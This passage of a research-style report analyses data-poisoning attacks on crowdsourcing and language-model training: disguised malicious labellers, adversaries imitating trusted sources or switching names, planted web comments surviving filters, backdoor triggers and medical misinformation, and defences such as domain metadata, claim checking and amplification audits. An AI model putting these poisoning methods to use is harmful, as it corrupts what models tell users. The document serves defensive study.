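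influence = ln[reliability ÷ (1 − reliability)]

A worker with a reliability of 0.9 has an influence of about 2.2, more than five times that of a worker at 0.6. Influence is zero at 0.5 and negative below that, so a worker who is nearly always wrong helps the system find the right label. Constant disagreement therefore removes an attacker's influence when votes are weighted by reliability, although Miao and colleagues point out that it may be the best attack against a simple majority vote.

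In this attack, malicious workers raise their estimated reliability by agreeing with honest workers on items whose labels they are unlikely to overturn. They give wrong labels on items where the outcome is easier to change. The researchers compared this attack with two simpler ones, random labelling and constant disagreement, on three sets of real labels.

In one set, 64 honest workers had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs showed real enjoyment. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the disguised attack changed the system's verdict on nearly half of the photographs, while the simpler attacks had little effect. Even two malicious workers could change more than 10% of the verdicts by labelling 250 photographs each, slightly fewer than the honest workers' average of about 277.

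When 5% of the workers were malicious, the disguised ones had high estimated reliability compared with the honest workers. Workers who always disagreed scored very low, and those who answered at random scored around 0.5.

The attack did much worse on a set of 1,000 tweets, where it never changed more than about 2% of verdicts. Each tweet had 20 honest labels, compared with about eight for each photograph, which suggests that having many honest contributors limits what a disguised minority can do. But the number of honest labels can't be the whole explanation, because the attack also changed a smaller share of verdicts in the remaining set, pairs of products, than it did for the photographs, even though each pair had only three honest labels.

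The main experiments were a worst case, because the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest label. When the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30% of the items, the disguised attack still beat the simpler ones, but by a smaller margin. A later paper, *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, presents attacks that don't require knowledge of the aggregation method.

These results compare different attacks on the same weighted system, so they measure how much an attacker gains by disguising itself, not whether equal weights would have been safer. They do show that a method designed to handle honest mistakes can fail when the errors are deliberate. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) makes the same criticism of related methods, most of which assume that workers are benign and that their errors are random.

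### Would it work on a language model?

Nobody appears to have tested a source that earns a language model's trust and then starts making false statements. The closest evidence is the tag experiment in which a false definition with a tag that was right 19 times out of 20 outweighed the evidence against it. However, that tag's false statements were mixed in with the true ones from the start.

An adversary could easily copy nineteen true statements from an encyclopaedia for each lie, but copied facts may not earn much trust. Developers remove many duplicates, and Sobel's adviser had to provide information that was valuable as well as accurate. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' number task suggests that something similar holds in training, since the tags stopped mattering once the definitions added no new information. An adversary might therefore need accurate facts that are hard to find elsewhere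 but still help to predict other documents. A local news site might have such facts.

Crowdsourcing systems also rate a worker on one narrow task, whereas a website may cover many subjects. Its record in one subject may be of little use for judging it in another, given the domain-specific patterns that Ying and colleagues found.

### If language models only penalise bad sources

All three routes depend on a trusted source having more influence than an unknown one, and the tag experiments don't establish whether it does. If the model only discounts bad sources, an adversary can do as well with a new identity as by posing as a trusted source.

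Suppose that trusted and unknown sources both have weight 1 and distrusted ones have weight 0.5. If a share d of the honest documents comes from distrusted sources and the adversary publishes only under new names, source weights multiply the false date's odds by

1 ÷ (1 − 0.5d)

This factor is never below 1, so source weights give no protection against an adversary who keeps changing names. They do less harm than the earlier weights, though, which could multiply the odds by up to 6. The factor is 1.1 when d is 20% and 1.8 when d is 90%, and it can't exceed 2.

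To escape a low source weight, an adversary would only have to abandon each name once other text had contradicted it. The feedback that reduces trust in an imitated cue wouldn't prevent this, because every new name starts with no record of contradicted claims. Source weights would still reduce the influence of careless authors and of known propaganda sites that keep their names.

This holds only if a language model has not learned a default level of trust for unfamiliar sources. If most new websites in the training data are of poor quality, the model could learn to treat their shared features as signs of unreliability. Honest new sources would then start at a disadvantage, and an adversary would again benefit from imitating an established source.

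### Where the additive model fails

Most importantly, the additive model gives odds, but people see only answers. A language model that usually outputs its most likely answer may switch from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the odds pass 1, much as in Tian and Rizoiu's direct questions about capitals. Source weights then matter a lot when the two sides are close and hardly at all otherwise. The number of pages an adversary needs to match the honest ones is therefore a better guide to its influence than the change in the odds.

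The same problem makes it hard to estimate source weights from a model's answers. When TechNews was right three times out of four, GPT-3 gave TechNews's version 92% of the time. If the answers reflected only the weights of two equally frequent accounts, TechNews would need 11.5 times the weight of its rival, but its record justified odds of only 3 to 1.

The effects of documents may not be additive either. If there are already so many honest pages that more support for the truth has no effect, giving them extra weight doesn't help, while extra weight for disguised pages still helps the lie. The break-even point then moves from t to its value for a data void. With weights of 3 and 0.5 and 80% of honest pages carrying the cue, a campaign that disguised half its pages would gain from source weights, although the additive model predicts that it would lose. The gain might be too small to change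 any answers, because a subject with that much honest text is hard to poison anyway.

Finally, a source weight may not belong to the training document, although the additive model requires the cue to act while the language model learns. If the truthful-persona explanation is right, the wording of the question or later fine-tuning could reverse the advantage of a disguise even if H, L and the number of planted pages stayed the same.

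## Which defences keep source trust useful and deny it to imitators?

In the additive model, weighing sources reduces an adversary's influence only if the trusted cue is rarer among planted documents than among honest ones. A developer can help keep it rare among planted documents by training the language model to rely on cues that outsiders can't reproduce. Whether outsiders can reproduce a cue depends mostly on who produces it.

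| Cue | Who produces it | What an imitator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, layout, names of institutions | the author | the ability to write that way |
| Quality score | the developer's classifier, from the author's text | text that the classifier rates highly |
| Domain name in the crawl record | the developer, from the page's address | a page, or part of one, on that domain |

A quality score depends on how the author writes, even though it may look like the developer's own judgement. The domain name is harder to fake, because a web crawler records the address of every page it fetches. Putting an encyclopaedia's name at the top of a page about the Karsten Bridge doesn't change that record.

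### Training with the address attached

Developers can give a model this information through metadata conditioning, which adds a label to each training document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* describes a two-phase version. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, and the model learns to predict the document but not the label. For the last 10%, the documents have no labels, so that the model also works without them.

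A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% across ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens of this training. Without the final phase, the average fell to 50.3%. Ordinary training reached 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

Later tests support part of this result. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* didn't reproduce the benefit of the two-phase version. It did find that when 90% of documents had their full address throughout training, 60 billion tokens gave the same performance that otherwise took 100 billion. This benefit appeared only when the test prompts included five worked examples. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of news text, found that keeping such labels in pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding them to the prompt. Most of that benefit probably came from the address, partly because it identifies the outlet.

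*Beyond URLs* found that a finely graded quality score speeds up training about as much as the URL does, while a coarse score doesn't help. A developer could use either the fine score or the URL for efficiency, but the URL seems better for resisting imitators, because high scores go to the kind of writing an imitator would copy.

No one appears to have published a test of metadata conditioning against poisoned data, so we can only guess at its value as a defence. Clear source labels might widen the gap between how much a model trusts reliable sources and how much it trusts unreliable ones. That would make plain lies from unknown sites less effective, but it would also make lies planted on a trusted domain more effective. The final phase of training, which omits the labels, could be another weakness, because the model would then have only the cues written into a planted page to judge it by.

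Authors also have some control over the label, because they choose their own domain names. In the two-phase experiments, starting a prompt with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, gave 60.9% accuracy on a set of common-sense questions, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved the answers. The model had evidently learned something from the words in addresses, so a new site with a reputable-sounding name might gain unearned trust.

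Replacing each domain name with a meaningless code didn't reduce the training benefit, and it should stop imitators from gaining trust through reputable-sounding names. Nobody has tested whether it does. It would also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A small hospital's new website, for example, would start with no record, even if its real address would have shown that it belonged to a hospital.

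A developer could also label only well-known domains and mark the rest "unknown", but a careful local historian's site would then get the same label as a spammer's. The model also seems to perform slightly worse this way. Labelling only the most common 2% of domains, which supplied 65% of the documents, gave a lower average score than labelling all of them, though the difference was small and the researchers ran each version only once.

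Labels could also help after a developer discovers an attack. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to link their responses to tags for the datasets responsible. A developer can then make the model refuse to give responses that depend on a particular dataset, without retraining it. Mo and colleagues report that the tracing was accurate and that the models kept their general abilities. To use this against a planted page, a developer would need tags much more specific than "web text", and the model would also refuse to give responses that depend on honest authors' work under the same tag.

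### One label for the whole page

A domain label doesn't distinguish an article from the comments below it, and neither do filters. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, not far below the 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Rule-based checks kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that were left. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

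One page with a planted comment claiming that gravity doesn't exist in Australia scored about 300 times the quality classifier's minimum for its topic. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. This didn't significantly improve the comments' chances of surviving the filters, probably because the rest of the page mostly determines the result. The estimated reach is still small, so most attempts would fail.

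Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia.

| Planted text | Documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger phrase for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger phrase | 1.2% |
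| Exact repetition of earlier text | 1.0% |

Rewriting therefore removes most backdoors but leaves about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. It also gives every document the same encyclopaedic style, so style no longer gives any document an advantage. Imitators gain nothing by copying that style, but a crude lie from a forum now has it too. Honest amateurs who write badly might benefit, as long as the paraphrase preserves their facts.

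Later fine-tuning weakened the planted preferences most in larger models. When planted text made up 0.1% of training tokens, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest, though about 18% to 21% remained in the largest at lower poisoning rates. The form of the planted text also mattered. Claims without question and answer labels, which look most like ordinary web text, had no remaining effect in the largest model.

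This was a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning, and developers shouldn't count on it. The false capitals in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment survived a long period of training on unrelated text. Graf and colleagues measured only the planted preferences, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning also weakens true facts that few pages mention.

Graf and colleagues propose three more direct measures but don't test them. Developers could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, which were about 23% of the pages with comments. They could also compare successive crawls of a page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

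Removing comments would discard honest readers' corrections and, on some technical subjects, the only good explanation available. Giving less weight to pages with open comment forms seems worse, because the owner of a small blog would lose influence for letting readers respond. Keeping the comments but labelling them separately would do less harm, and the model could learn how reliable they are. This approach combines two existing ideas but needs testing. Websites could also help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

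### Checking the claim instead of its source

Another approach is to ignore sources and check whether each claim is true. This is rarely possible for training data, because the collections are so large that expert screening would be impractical and prohibitively expensive, as *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* notes. Developers can check a model's answers instead.

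In the best-known test, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding AI-written medical misinformation. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre whose researchers ran the study, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Common benchmarks didn't reveal which medical models were poisoned. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that a good benchmark score can't be the main evidence that a medical model is safe.

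One defence compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, which is a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 random passages, in which the system marked any claim it couldn't verify as potential misinformation. It detected 91.9% of the harmful content. Imitating a trusted source wouldn't help an adversary, because the check doesn't depend on where a claim came from.

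A detection rate doesn't measure how often the system flags true statements. Suppose a model makes 100,000 medical statements and 1,000 of them are harmful. At a detection rate of 91.9%, the system would catch 919 of those. If it also flagged 5% of the harmless statements, a figure invented for this example, there would be 4,950 false alarms, and about five out of six warnings would be wrong.

Obscure truths are the most likely to cause such false alarms. If a general version of the system had no entry for the Karsten Bridge in its database, it would flag both 1913 and 1931 as the opening year. It would warn users about the false year but give them no reason to prefer the true one. Claim checking is therefore weakest in data voids, where planted claims already have the least competition. Medicine suits claim checking unusually well because researchers have spent years building databases of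 medical facts.

The database used to check claims also needs sources. Many biomedical knowledge graphs draw on the published literature. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt these graphs with AI-generated text. Someone who builds a graph from the literature must still decide which papers to trust, so checking claims against it can shift the problem of source trust to the builder without solving it.

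The two approaches could be combined by relying on a database wherever it has an answer. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that source reliability labels should not determine a fact-checking model's verdicts, partly because people can dispute the ratings. This is a good rule when other evidence exists. When only one or two pages cover a subject, the source may be nearly all the evidence, and the model should probably express more doubt rather than choose a side.

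### Counting sources instead of pages

Denying an imitator the trusted cue achieves little if the imitator can publish more pages instead, reworded so that near-duplicate removal misses them. Removing near-duplicates by comparing whole documents also does little against repeated comments, because the same comment can appear below fifty different articles.

Removing duplicates slightly reduces what a model learns about obscure subjects. A local fact may exist online only as copies of one notice, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store less of what they see less often.

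A stricter rule would count how many sources had found something out for themselves. Statisticians use a simple formula for groups of observations that tend to share errors. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two pages, then n pages are worth

effective number of pages = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Every page counts in full when ρ is 0, but when ρ is above 0 the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many pages an adversary adds. The figures below are invented.

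| Pages | Number | Correlation assumed | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated posts that the developer recognises as such | 50 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The same posts, with their connection well hidden | 50 | 0.1 | 8.5 |
| Honest pages whose authors each checked the date | 12 | 0.05 | 7.7 |
| Honest pages that all rely on one local history book | 12 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The rule works very well if the developer can tell which pages are connected. Otherwise, the fifty posts outweigh even the twelve careful pages. The last row shows that the rule also disadvantages honest sources, since a true date from a single good book counts for no more than a recognised campaign. A developer who required three independent sources would lose many local records. Graf and colleagues also point out that an adversary could more easily saturate a language with little text online, and honest corroboration is likely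 to be scarce in the same languages.

The best evidence for corroboration comes from crowdsourcing, where Miao and colleagues' disguised attack changed very few verdicts when each item had twenty honest labels. The formula only illustrates how a similar rule might work for training data. Schuster and colleagues' fine-tuning against repetition reduced a similar weakness, but only for documents in a prompt. The same limit applies to instructions to ignore an outlet, because a model isn't given the outlet's name when it answers from its weights.

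### Measuring amplification before release

To know which of these defences a model needs, a developer has to measure how much an imitator would gain. In an amplification audit, the developer would train copies of the same model on the same false claims, with and without a source cue, then ask them about the claims without mentioning any source. The cue's amplification is the effect of training with the cue divided by the effect of training without it.

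*Believe It or Not* in effect reports such an audit for institution names, with a result of about 1. No developer appears to have published a similar audit for the cues in its own training data.

Sutradhar and Roger's work suggests some precautions, such as including true facts with each cue. When they took false claims from public datasets, they kept only those that the original model rejected. An audit that tests claims in only one format could also be misleading. At one stage of training, Qwen3-8B accepted a new false fact without citing the prompt 77% of the time when the fact was presented as a single sentence, but only about 40% of the time when it was presented as a document.

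A developer would need about 2,500 separate claims in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the invented bridge example (6% wrong answers against 8%) at the usual 5% significance level. With ten documents of 500 tokens for each claim, each copy of the model would train on about 13 million extra tokens, which is very little for a large developer. Comparing the probabilities of the false answers, instead of counting wrong answers, would probably require fewer claims.

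Jia and Wu's method of moving or removing a label is the closest thing to a tested audit procedure, and it reveals dependence on the label that an ordinary test misses. In one experiment, only about 61 of 6,000 training questions had a label marking the correct answer. One model answered more than 81% of test questions correctly without labels, but only 47.8% when the label marked a wrong answer. A model that had never trained with labels scored 81.5% with the same misleading labels. Telling models to ignore the label hardly helped, as two models trained on fully labelled data still followed it 97% and 100% of the time.

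However, their procedure would miss a cue that affected only learning. To detect such a cue, a developer needs to compare training with and without it.

If an audit finds high amplification, the developer can remove the cue or make it less predictive of the right answer. Jia and Wu suggest both for labels that the model was never meant to use, but they haven't tested either in a real training pipeline. If the cue is an author's style, rewriting all documents would have a similar effect to removing a label. A developer might accept some amplification for a domain label, because fewer adversaries can obtain the domain.

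An audit does not disadvantage obscure sources, and it could measure how much other defences disadvantage them. The developer would repeat the audit with true claims, attributing some to established domains and some to unknown ones. If the model learned half as much from the unknown domains, honest newcomers would need roughly twice as many pages to have the same influence.
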